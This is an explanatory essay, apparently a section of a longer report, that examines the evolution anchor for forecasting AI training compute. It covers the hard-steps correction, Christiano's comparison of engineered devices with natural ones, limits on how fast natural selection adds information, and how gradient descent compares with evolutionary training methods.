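On average, the hard steps are evenly spaced, and the time left after the last one is as long as the gap between any two. Recent estimates suggest the Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years, so humans appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period. That fits four hard steps best. Seven are possible but less likely, since only 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would then have completed the steps as early as ours did.

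The timing limits the number of hard steps but does not show how hard they were. The economist Robin Hanson compares them to locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour, and supposes that we hear only about the successes. Shulman and Bostrom point out that in those cases, even a lock that would normally take a million years to pick will have taken only 12 to 18 minutes on average. So the record can look the same whether a step was moderately or extremely unlikely.

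### Disputes about which steps were hard

Mills and colleagues collected the hard steps that other researchers had proposed. The five most popular were the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Only the last clearly falls within the period that Cotra counts, which starts with the first neurons.

Mills and colleagues doubt that any of the five was hard. A change that seems to have happened once may have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving, or the first lineage to make it may have prevented others from doing the same. The capture of a photosynthetic bacterium that led to plants and algae, more than a billion years ago, seems to be unique, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had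 died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

Mills and colleagues also explain humans' late arrival without invoking luck. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only the last 9% or so of the Earth's history. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but they propose a test. If there are no hard steps, astronomers should find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on old, Earth-like planets.

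Watson defends the model but accepts that the environment caused long delays. Allowing 1.5 billion years for them reduces the best estimate from four hard steps to two or three, including the emergence of humans. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to support their conjecture that the two main obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language. In each case, a code and the machinery to interpret it had to develop together, since neither is much use alone. If they are right, one of the hardest steps occurred in the human line, where we can't use convergent evolution to judge how much luck it took.

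The most important question for AI is whether the step from apes to humans was hard, and the model does not answer it. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil argues that apes became humans too quickly for the step to have been hard. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, and if they were as close together as apes and humans, there would have to be about 100 of them. This is a good argument if only apes could have taken the step, because with a billion habitable years left, a hard step would have only about a 1% chance of happening in the first ten million. But Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, which would be long enough for a hard step. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has happened since our line split from the chimpanzees',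 and one would be enough to undermine the upper bound.

### Calculating the correction

The simplest correction is to divide evolution's computation by its probability of success. Erdil uses Hanson's model of how expanding civilisations spread through the universe to estimate that a planet had about a 10^-20 chance of producing such a civilisation in roughly ten billion years. Dividing evolution's 10^41 FLOP by that probability gives 10^61 FLOP.

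That is probably far too much. The AI researcher John Schulman pointed out that running many searches in parallel and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search for longer. In the hard-steps model, a longer search keeps the steps it has already completed, whereas a new planet starts from nothing. Because the probability grows as t^n, raising it from 10^-20 to roughly even odds takes about 10^(20/n) times as long, and therefore that many times as much computation. The results for different numbers of steps are:

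| Hard steps (n) | Correction (orders of magnitude) | Corrected total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 | 5 × 10^42 |
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 2 | 10 | 10^51 |
| 1 | 20 | 10^61 |

Ahuja and Schmidt give Hanson's estimate as about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. They summarise Erdil's correction as up to six orders of magnitude, which raises Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to as much as 10^47. The correction could be larger if there were fewer steps, because the same total improbability would be divided among fewer of them. Watson's two or three steps would imply a correction of seven to ten orders of magnitude if the total probability were still 10^-20, but that figure comes from Hanson's model and may not fit Watson's.

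The calculation also includes luck that a lab doesn't need, because a lab does not have to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells. The table therefore also shows the correction for a single hard step since the first neurons, which is about 20/n orders of magnitude if all n steps were equally hard. If they were not, that step could account for anywhere from almost none of the luck to almost all of it.

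### When to apply it

An estimate of how much computation evolution actually used on Earth needs no correction, since luck does not change what happened. People can also leave the correction out of an estimate of what a rerun would need if they accept the self-indication assumption, agree with Mills and colleagues that there were no hard steps, or think that all the luck came before neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt add that it can be left out if everything relevant to general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years, but this case depends on Erdil's disputed argument about apes.

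Adding the full six orders of magnitude makes sense for someone who rejects self-indication and thinks the evolution of brains included a very improbable step. It also makes sense as a precaution for someone who wants an upper bound that is likely to hold even if we were lucky. Adding them to Erdil's 10^45 FLOP would give 10^51 FLOP, which would be excessive because his bound is already deliberately loose.

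Most estimators will be unsure, so they should apply the correction in part by weighting each possibility. Suppose a rerun has a 20% chance of needing 10^47 FLOP and an 80% chance of needing 10^41. The median is still 10^41, but the average is 2 × 10^46, almost all of it from the less likely case. Averaging the exponents instead gives about 2 × 10^42, which is not close to either. It is better to keep both figures, with 10^41 as the central estimate and 10^47 as the cautious upper bound. Given the evidence from octopuses and crows, a large correction for the whole history of brains seems unlikely, but we have much less evidence about the last stretch of that history.

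The correction weakens evolution as an upper bound, but it is little evidence of how efficient engineers are. Multiplying the estimate of evolution's computation by a million would make a successful lab look a million times more efficient relative to evolution, without any change in the lab. A change that random mutation rarely produces might be easy to design, or it might be just as hard for gradient descent to find. Shulman and Bostrom stress that even if intelligence was easy to evolve, we need separate evidence that engineers can build it. They also describe a kind of bad luck that could affect both evolution and engineers. An early type of nervous system might spread so widely that it keeps out a better one, and AI researchers might likewise commit to a design that leads nowhere, although people can change course more easily than evolution can.

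## Comparing human-made devices with natural ones

One way to compare engineers with natural selection is to look at problems both have solved. Engineers have built machines that clean blood, pump blood, capture sunlight, store energy, detect light and fly. If these machines usually fall short of their natural counterparts by about the same factor, that factor might also apply to AI, in which case a model would need that many times the brain's computation to do what a brain does.

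Cotra needed such a factor because the brain's speed does not change from year to year. A forecaster who assumed that AI would need exactly 10^15 FLOP/s would have reached the same figure in 1980 as in 2020, as if forty years of work on algorithms had made no difference. But the gap between human and natural designs can shrink as engineers improve.

Cotra's evidence came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, whose table Astral Codex Ten reprinted. It gives each gap in orders of magnitude. Some entries differ from the results of Christiano's own calculations, so both appear here:

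| Device | Natural counterpart | Measure | Gap in Christiano's table | Gap in the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidneys | Energy to run | 3 worse | 2 to 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy to run | 1 to 2 worse | 1 to 2 worse |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Share of sunlight converted | 1 better | A little better |
| Solar panel | Fast-growing water plant | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 4 worse | 4 worse |
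| Plant that turns electricity into liquefied gas | Liver turning sugar into fat | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 2 worse | 3 worse |
| V100 chip | Brain | FLOP/s per watt | 1 to 2 worse | 1.5 worse |
| V100 chip | Brain | Energy to make | 4 worse | 5 worse |
| Camera sensor | Eye | Performance at a given power | 3 to 4 worse | 3 to 4 worse |
| Moving machines | Moving animals | Energy to run | 2 worse | None |

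Christiano concluded that human-made devices typically need two to three orders of magnitude more energy or mass than natural ones for the same performance, and that manufacturing costs add another two to four orders of magnitude. He had expected the gap to be larger and less regular.

The manufacturing figures are the rougher ones. Christiano estimates the energy used to make a device by dividing its price by an electricity price of $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. For an organ, he counts the energy in its fat and protein, about one kilowatt-hour per kilogram. But a device's price also covers wages, patents and profits, so this could exaggerate nature's advantage by up to a factor of ten. Manufacturing costs also matter less for a forecast in FLOP, because the cost of making chips is counted separately, in the price of computation.

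The row for movement has almost no supporting evidence. Christiano notes that a 20-kilogram robot arm lifts 5 kilograms, while a 4-kilogram human arm lifts 20 kilograms. The human arm therefore lifts 20 times as much relative to its weight, but this compares strength, and the row is about energy.

### The kidney

A home dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, and a patient uses it for about ten hours a week, or 6% of the time, so its average draw is about 170 watts. The whole body uses about 80 watts. Christiano did not know how much of that goes to the kidneys, so he assumed that they use energy in proportion to their mass, which is about 0.5% of the body's. That gives roughly 0.5 watts, so the machine uses about 340 times as much power as the kidneys, a difference of 2.5 orders of magnitude.

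The assumption is wrong because some organs use far more energy than their mass suggests. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Bostrom and Sandberg note that the brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but accounts for about 20% of its energy use, and that the brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together consume 70% of the energy the body uses at rest. Physiologists usually put the kidneys' share at 7% to 10%, or 6 to 8 watts. By that estimate, the machine uses only 20 to 30 times as much energy as the kidneys.

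However, ordinary dialysis clears only about a tenth as much waste as a healthy pair of kidneys. To match the kidneys, a machine would have to run about ten times as long, which would bring the gap back to 200 or 300 times. Christiano's figure is about right, but only because two tenfold errors cancel.

Christiano's estimate of the manufacturing gap for the same dialysis machine also depends on a judgement call. A $15,000 machine can serve 15 patients, so each patient's share costs $1,000, equivalent to 20,000 kilowatt-hours. A kidney contains about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, so the gap is five orders of magnitude. Christiano reduces it to four because the dialysis industry has a reputation for inefficiency, though he makes no such allowance for other industries.

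### The chip

The V100 is a chip that Nvidia released in 2017 and that many laboratories used to train neural networks. One TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, so Christiano's comparison is:

V100: 50 TFLOP/s ÷ 300 W = 0.17 TFLOP/s per watt

Brain: 1,000 TFLOP/s ÷ 20 W = 50 TFLOP/s per watt

By this estimate, the brain is 300 times more energy-efficient than the chip. A commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* cites a similar figure for the machines of 2020, about 0.1 TFLOP/s per watt. Christiano then reduces the gap by a factor of about 10, to about 30 times, for three reasons. The chip uses 16-bit numbers when 8 bits would probably be enough to imitate a brain, it moves more data for each FLOP, and 1,000 TFLOP/s is a high estimate for the brain.

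Nvidia's B200, a chip in wide use in 2026, narrows the gap. Its peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 2,250 TFLOP/s at 1,000 watts. Christiano counted the V100 at 40% of its peak speed. Counted the same way, the B200 performs 0.9 TFLOP/s per watt, so the brain is about 55 times as energy-efficient. With 8-bit numbers, the chip is twice as fast and the brain is about 28 times as efficient, before any of Christiano's other adjustments.

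The uncertainty about the brain's computing speed is much larger than the difference between the two chips. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, a B200 working with 8-bit numbers is nearly four times more efficient than the brain. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range, the B200 is nearly 3,000 times less efficient.

### Flight

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, planned a more systematic comparison. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 candidate problems, including swimming, jumping, liver function and heat insulation. For each one, AI Impacts wanted to know how long engineers took to match nature's best design and then to double its performance, and whether progress changed pace around that point. It also wanted to know how efficient the first successful machines were, how soon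 more efficient ones followed, and how closely the machines resembled the natural design. The answers could have shown whether engineering has any regular relationship to evolution. The plan was published without results, and the case studies AI Impacts published later are about flight.

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with ten machines. One measure is the distance travelled per unit of energy, and the other multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass. These are the middle estimates for some of the flyers, with a corrected figure for one plane:

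| Flyer | Distance per energy (m/kJ) | Mass × distance per energy (kg⋅m/J) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane) | 32 | 0.12 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.13 | 0.042 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, as published | 1,490 | 112 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, at one battery charge a day | 24 | 1.8 |

On one kilojoule, about a quarter of a food calorie, a butterfly flies 350 kilometres and a jumbo jet flies two millimetres, so the butterfly is 170 million times more efficient by distance alone. But the butterfly weighs 0.6 grams, while the jet carries hundreds of people. When the measure accounts for mass, the jet is three times more efficient. Whether nature or engineering is more efficient therefore depends on the measure used.

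The butterfly's figures are also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) describes them as very rough estimates from a few confusing papers. According to *Flights of wonder*, the post that announced the results, researchers have estimated how monarchs fly by attaching plasticine to dead ones and throwing them across a room.

That post concluded that evolution had mostly won. The albatross beat the best machine on mass times distance by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7, and the butterfly beat every machine on distance by a factor of thousands. In 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr, an uncrewed solar-powered plane, which appeared to beat the albatross on mass times distance by a factor of 50.

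The Zephyr's lead comes from an accounting mistake. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides a flight of 56,000 kilometres by the energy in one full battery, although the plane recharges from sunlight every day. AI Impacts gives the flight's length as 26 days, which was the previous record, but the US Army report it quotes gives 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. If the plane used roughly one charge a day, its score falls from 112 to 1.8, slightly below the albatross's. AI Impacts left out the sunlight because it also left out the wind that helps an albatross, but the two are not equivalent, since sunlight powers the plane's motors and wind does not power a bird's muscles.

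AI Impacts treats the results as weak evidence. It looked at only a few flying machines and animals, and neither engineers nor natural selection had optimised any of them purely for distance or for mass times distance.

### When engineers should do better

Bostrom and Sandberg offer a way to predict when human-made devices will outperform natural ones. Their "evolution heuristic" is meant for judging proposals to improve the human body. For each proposed change, they ask why we haven't already evolved that way if it would be an improvement. They describe three kinds of good answer, which also apply to machines.

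Human-made devices may not face the limits that shaped natural ones. Food was scarce for our ancestors, so a brain that used more energy could have killed them, and the width of the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head. A data centre has neither problem. A dialysis machine plugs into the wall, so its designers had little reason to save energy, and part of the gap in that row may reflect that rather than a lack of skill.

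People may also want something different from what natural selection favours. Bostrom and Sandberg illustrate this with a mediocre technician who could never design a car but can easily turn a BMW into a device for collecting rain. A leaf belongs to a plant that has to grow, survive insects and reproduce, while a solar panel only has to produce electricity. An AI model likewise doesn't need to digest food or find a mate. Cotra guessed that leaving out abilities people needed only in their ancestral environment would reduce the computation required about tenfold.

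Finally, engineers have materials and tools that evolution could not use. They can purify silicon in a furnace and make transistors that switch billions of times a second, far faster than any neuron. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this answer, because evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers still can't do with the best technology.

On this account, the gap should vary widely. Engineers should do well when the goal is narrow, energy is cheap and new materials help, and badly when they have to reproduce everything an organ does. That fits the two rows for solar power: the panel converts more sunlight, but the plant builds itself out of air and water at very little cost. The heuristic's implications for AI are less clear, because it was designed for small changes to a body that already works. Bostrom and Sandberg compare such changes to fitting new wheels on a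 car, which is much easier than building the car.

### Is the gap constant?

Christiano's estimates for human-made devices range from one order of magnitude better than nature to four worse. If we take the middle of each range, the nine rows average 2.3 orders of magnitude worse, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Cotra read the evidence as about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse, give or take 1. The standard deviation is close to Cotra's only if we leave out the share of sunlight converted, the one row where human-made devices do better. The average is then 2.7 and the standard deviation 1.1.

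The comparison also depends on which devices the table includes. Christiano points out that an artificial organ 100 times less efficient than the real one would often be useless to a patient, so nobody tries to build it. Scientists also don't understand some of the liver's functions well enough to copy them. The table therefore leaves out many of engineering's worst failures. It also leaves out some of engineering's greatest successes, such as arithmetic, where a cheap calculator beats any brain by many orders of magnitude.

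In December 2025, people debated the method in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). One commenter defended Cotra's approach but was worried by its claim that the gap at any given time is roughly the same in every field. The commenter thought the evidence for this was small and fragile, and suggested what would make it more convincing.

Forecasters would need to compare more devices, make more precise estimates, and follow a fixed rule for choosing what to measure. The result for the butterfly and the jet depends heavily on that choice, and the commenter did not feel able to repeat the comparison while staying faithful to what Christiano intended.

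Another test is to repeat the comparison for earlier dates, such as 1950 or 2000. If the gap is always about the same across fields, it must shrink at about the same rate in all of them. The evidence already available suggests that it doesn't:

- **Chips.** A Celeron processor from 2000 performed 500 million FLOP/s on 20 watts, which made it two million times less efficient than the brain on Christiano's figures. The V100 had cut that to 300 times by 2017, an improvement of nearly four orders of magnitude in 17 years.
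- **Solar panels.** Their price has fallen by about two orders of magnitude since the 1960s.
- **Flight.** On mass times distance, the Wright Flyer of 1903 was about 50 times worse than an albatross. The Boeing 747-400, which entered service in 1989, was about four times worse. That is an improvement of about one order of magnitude in 86 years.

Because the rates differ so much, the gaps could be similar at one date only by coincidence. A weaker version of the rule, limited to carefully chosen measures, could still be true, but nobody has said which measures those are.

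The commenter also wanted a theory of why the gap should be constant, and sketched one. If evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible design, how well each does might depend mainly on how much of the space of possible designs it has effectively searched. The gap would then be about the same in every field, as long as the problem was complicated enough and both were optimizing the thing being measured.

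The theory is reasonable, but its conditions often fail. A good solar panel converts about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches it into electricity, so no future panel can be more than five times better on that measure. Natural selection also exerted little pressure to improve some of the things engineers care about, such as carrying hundreds of passengers. Nobody has shown that intelligence meets the conditions better than these examples do.

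### What the penalty measures

David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem in a 2026 comment that Scott Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*. The penalty of 2.5 orders of magnitude is meant to measure how far AI algorithms lagged behind the brain in 2020, but it comes from facts about kidneys, leaves and the energy efficiency of chips, most of which have little to do with algorithms. Schneider-Joseph argues that the same method would have given a very similar penalty 20 years earlier or later. Alexander had not heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

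The penalty would probably have changed somewhat, because chips, cameras and solar panels improved so much over those years. This strengthens the objection, because better transistors or cheaper silicon can change the penalty, while a breakthrough in learning algorithms would not change any row of the table.

The chip's running cost doesn't belong in the calculation, because Cotra wanted to know how many more FLOP a model needs than a brain. A chip that uses a lot of energy makes each FLOP more expensive, but that isn't evidence that the model needs more of them. The forecast already accounts for the energy cost in the price of computation.

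The table also doesn't measure how much search each design took. Engineers developed a working dialysis machine within a few decades, while natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce the kidney, so a machine that uses 300 times as much energy may still have come from a far more efficient search. We therefore can't infer from Christiano's gap whether laboratories need more or less than evolution's 10^41 FLOP. The commenter in the 2025 debate raised a related doubt by asking why forecasters should compare the sizes of a brain and a network rather than the computation needed to train each.

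Cotra applied less than the full penalty of 2.5 orders of magnitude to the size of the model. The tenfold increase over the brain also reflects a comparison of AI models with animals and an allowance for abilities that AI doesn't need, and Cotra added two orders of magnitude to the standard deviation. The lifetime anchor has its own similar penalty. Even a modest penalty greatly increases training compute, because a larger network also needs more training data. In Cotra's model, the amount of data grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, so training compute grows as the 1.8 power. A network ten times larger needs about 60 times as much training compute. The full penalty would have multiplied training compute by about 30,000.

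The best defence of the method is that forecasters can't avoid making some assumption about the gap. Leaving the penalty out means assuming that engineers exactly match nature, which has even less support. The commenter who worried about the constant gap agreed that the argument was "kind of crazy" in an absolute sense, but defended it in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* as the "worst form of timelines prediction except all the other approaches". Alexander similarly found the table useful because it suggests that nature's lead is usually finite and often only a few orders of magnitude, which a forecaster can add to the error bars. Yudkowsky replied in the 2025 debate that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things.

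Alexander's use of the table is easier to justify than Cotra's. The comparisons involving kidneys and cameras are a good reason to be unsure by a couple of orders of magnitude about how much computation a human-level model needs to run, but they give little reason to raise the central estimate. The table would look the same whether the algorithms of 2020 were nearly as good as the brain's or a million times worse.

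## Comparing natural selection with the way AI is designed and trained

A finished brain or AI system reveals little about how much searching went into it, so we have to compare natural selection and AI development directly. Natural selection varies genomes through mutation and, in sexual species, by mixing two parents' genes. An animal's whole life yields only one score, the number of offspring it leaves, which doesn't show which genes were responsible.

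AI labs run one search inside another. Researchers choose a network's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), training method and data, mostly by trial and error, and gradient descent then tunes the network's parameters. Gradient descent has a large, measurable advantage over natural selection, but the advantage of the researchers' own search is much harder to measure.

### How much information selection can add

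Geneticists can measure in bits what selection achieves. A gene pool gains one bit when selection settles which of two equally common variants every animal carries. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) traces the idea to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who showed that the number of deaths needed to spread a variant through a population does not depend on how strongly selection favours it, and Motoo Kimura, who pointed out that this number equals the information gained. If one animal in 1,000 carries a variant at first, spreading it to all of them adds about ten bits, however long it takes.

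On this view, fertility limits how fast a species can evolve, because animals can only die in large numbers if they are born in large numbers. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, argues for a limit of about log2(N/2) bits per generation when each pair has N offspring. That is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation, the population doubles and then the less fit half dies. Without sex, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. Sex shuffles genes, which keeps the animals varied. The number of good bits has a standard deviation of about √G/2 at the start, and removing the less fit half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations.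 The gain is therefore on the order of √G, or several thousand bits per generation for a genome of 10^8 bits.

Yudkowsky found the same result by accident. His post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argued that natural selection in mammals is limited to about one bit per generation, but an addendum reports that a simple simulation of a sexual population failed to match that limit. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains the mismatch with an example in which animals carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average. The better and worse halves of the population then differ by roughly the square root of that number, so removing the worse half eliminates about 100 mutations at once.

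Worden objects that fitness does not add up in this way. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme fails, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. The objection holds for a broken enzyme but is less convincing for traits such as height, where thousands of genes each have a small effect and adding those effects works fairly well.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound that helps explain the disagreement. They compare where a population ends up under selection with where it would have ended up by chance, and measure the difference in bits. The most that selection can add in one generation is:

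k × N × C

N is the size of the population, k is the number of parents per offspring that selection helps to choose (one or two), and C measures how much fitness varies between animals. The early limits amounted to C alone. The new bound is about N times higher, but a population can only approach it when selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection mostly affects how quickly a variant spreads, which makes no difference to the final result. When selection is weak, variants spread mostly by chance, but selection slightly changes the odds for a great many genes. In one simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, selection maintained 88 bits of information, less than a tenth of a bit per gene.

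| Model | Assumption | Bits per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from fertility | Four offspring per pair | 1 |
| Limit from fertility | Sixteen offspring per pair | 3 |
| Additive fitness without sex | The population doubles, then half dies | About 1 |
| Additive fitness with sex | The same, with a genome of 10^8 bits | Several thousand |
| General bound | Weak selection, 10,000 animals, C = 0.03 | 600 |

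At 600 bits per generation, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it reversed earlier gains. The rate for our ancestors could be anywhere from a fraction of a bit to several hundred bits per generation.

### The genome is too small to describe a brain

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs, each of which can hold two bits, so it can store 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. Less than 15% of the genome shows detectable signs of selection. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so even if the whole genome were used to describe them, it would have less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each one. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain and for learning, while experience determines most of the details. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters,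 stored as 16-bit numbers, take up almost 500 times as much space as the whole genome.

Worden applies the speed limit to the past two million years, during which the human brain expanded greatly. If a generation lasted 20 years, that is 100,000 generations. At less than one bit per generation, the brain's design gained under 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. The 600 bits per generation in the table would allow 7.5 megabytes, which is still only 1% of the genome. So the difference between an ape's brain and ours can probably be described briefly, for example as a larger cortex and some changes to how it develops. But a short description can be hard to find, because there are 2^100,000 possible files of 100,000 bits and nearly all of them would be useless.

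Computation per bit of storage is a poor measure for comparing the efficiency of evolution and AI training. Evolution's 10^41 FLOP divided by the capacity of the human genome is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP per bit, while GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, needed about 10^11 FLOP per bit. Evolution's total also covers the genomes of every other animal, and the bits are not equally valuable. Many of a language model's bits record facts about the world, whereas the genome's bits describe something that can learn such facts. The two figures differ by 20 orders of magnitude mostly because of this difference in what the bits store.

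### What a gradient adds

A small example shows the advantage of gradient descent. A network with a million parameters performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, so this forward pass takes about 2 million FLOP. The training program then compares the prediction with the right answer and works backwards through the network, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about 4 million FLOP, so the program gets a correction for each of the million parameters using about 6 million FLOP in total.

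To get the same information, a program that could only run the network forwards would have to change one parameter, make the prediction again, and repeat this for every other parameter. That takes a million forward passes, or 2 × 10^12 FLOP, which is about 330,000 times as much computation.

Mutation changes things at random, so a closer comparison is with a program that nudges all the parameters in a random direction and keeps the change if it helps. With a million parameters, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the best one, and the error typically falls only 1/√1,000,000, or a thousandth, as steeply. The step must also be about a thousand times shorter, because most of it goes in useless directions, and a long step would do more harm there than good. If g is the steepness of the slope, L is how sharply it curves and d is the number of parameters, the best possible improvement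 from one step is roughly:

Gradient step: g² / 2L

Random step: g² / 2Ld

The random step achieves a millionth as much. It costs a third as much computation, so the overall disadvantage is again about 330,000.

Sexual reproduction does not close this gap. In MacKay's model with a genome of a million bits, half of them good at the start, the population gains at most about 400 good bits per generation, so it needs at least 1,250 generations to correct the other 500,000. A population of 1,000 that doubles before each round of selection would test 2.5 million individuals in that time. Gradient descent could solve the same problem in a single pass, because each bit's contribution to fitness doesn't depend on the others.

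The calculation of the 330,000-fold advantage assumes that the error is equally sensitive to changes in every direction. If only 100 directions matter, a random step achieves about a hundredth as much as a gradient step, instead of a millionth. The advantage also depends on having an accurate gradient. A choice between architectures has no gradient, and an agent trained only on whether it wins a game gets a much noisier gradient than a model trained to predict the next word.

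Natural selection tuned a compact genome rather than individual synapses, and brains tuned their own synapses with learning rules that may be much better than random trial. We therefore can't estimate how much computation a lab needs by dividing evolution's 10^41 FLOP by the number of parameters in the lab's model. Gradient descent has clearly replaced natural selection with a faster method only where engineers use it for something natural selection had to do, such as supplying the knowledge and reflexes an animal is born with.

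### Training networks by evolution

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used an evolutionary method called evolution strategies to train networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. The method makes many slightly altered copies of a network, scores each one, and moves the original towards the copies that did well. On 1,440 processor cores, it taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. On Atari games, it needed three to ten times as much experience as a standard gradient-based method, though it partly offset the extra computation by skipping the backward pass.

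Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber used a method closer to natural selection in the same year. They created 1,000 offspring per generation by mutating the best networks of the previous generation, without using gradients or averaging. Their networks had more than four million parameters and played several Atari games about as well as networks trained with the leading methods of the time. Few people had expected mutation to work at all on networks of that size.

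Researchers later applied the idea to language models. In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues adjusted every parameter of models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 altered copies at each step. Their method did better than the standard reinforcement learning methods on an arithmetic puzzle. The same year, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed to make the alterations, which allowed populations of hundreds of thousands. They also trained a small language model from scratch without gradients. In January 2026, researchers at Berkeley found that evolution strategies performed nearly as well as a standard method on mathematics and reasoning, with a similar amount of computation. However, the models lost more of their earlier abilities because evolution strategies made much larger changes to the parameters.

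These results narrow the gap for one kind of training. If a population of 30 can improve a model with billions of parameters, only a few directions can matter for that task, probably because the models had already learned language through gradient descent. Reinforcement learning also gives gradient descent little information, since a whole attempt at a puzzle may produce just one score. The gap remains large when a model learns from scratch and every word of text supplies an error to correct, as in the initial training of large language models, which still uses gradient descent.

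### One large run or millions of small lives

The comparison involves more than the training of a single network, because natural selection also discards most of what animals learn. Quintin Pope makes this argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a post about whether AI abilities will suddenly jump as human abilities did. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. When the animal dies, all those updates are lost, and selection makes one small adjustment to the gene pool. The next generation starts again with almost the same genome.

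Human culture partly escapes this problem. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns passed to the next, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

AI labs put their resources into learning instead. Pope says the best way known to use a given amount of computation is to train one big model rather than do "millions of different training runs for vastly tinier models". Small runs are useful for tuning. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Pope doubts that all of GPT-4's tuning took as much computation as its final run. Even if a lab uses ten times as much computation on experiments as on the final run, that ratio is tiny compared with a billion updates for each step of selection.

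Researchers have also tried methods in which an outer learning process searches for an inner one. Pope cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which used 10 to 40 times as much computation for the inner process as for the outer one. Researchers later found that removing nearly all of the inner process made little difference to performance.

Pope's argument explains why evolution's total is so large, but it doesn't show that the computation was wasted. Letting a brain learn may be the only way to find out whether it learns well. A lab that wants a better learning method must also train models and throw them away. The lab saves computation mainly on the tests themselves, because it can stop a bad run after an hour or try an idea on a model a thousand times smaller. In natural selection, each test lasts until the animal reproduces.

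In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn cuts the weight of the evolution anchor in Cotra's forecast from 10% to 3%. He argues mainly that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms and that AI systems can skip large parts of evolution by learning from human knowledge. With other changes, including smaller models and faster progress in algorithms, his best-guess version of the forecast has a median of 2036 instead of about 2052.

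The cut is reasonable if the anchor is a central estimate. Both reasons suggest that labs need less computation than evolution used, so they are less likely to need about the same amount. But the worked example and the 2025 experiments show that the size of the advantage depends heavily on the task, so the 3% figure is a judgement that no calculation supports. Neither reason is evidence against 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound.

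### Other advantages on each side

Engineers can think about a change before they try it. They can also copy a part from another group's model within days of its publication, whereas a mammal cannot acquire an octopus's eye. They can even copy what evolution has produced, as they did when studies of the visual cortex inspired an early design for image-recognition networks. Engineers can keep working on an idea for years while it performs badly, but under natural selection every intermediate animal must survive and reproduce. One result is a nerve to the larynx that runs from the brain down into the chest and back up. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long, but no series of small, useful changes would have shortened it.

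Natural selection has advantages too. It tests about 10^21 animals at once, on Cotra's figures. This saves time but not computation, because the total of 10^41 FLOP already counts every animal. A more important advantage is that animals live in the real world, which nobody has to build or simulate, and where weaknesses make them less likely to survive and reproduce. A lab has to build its tests, and a model may do well on them without having the ability they are supposed to measure.

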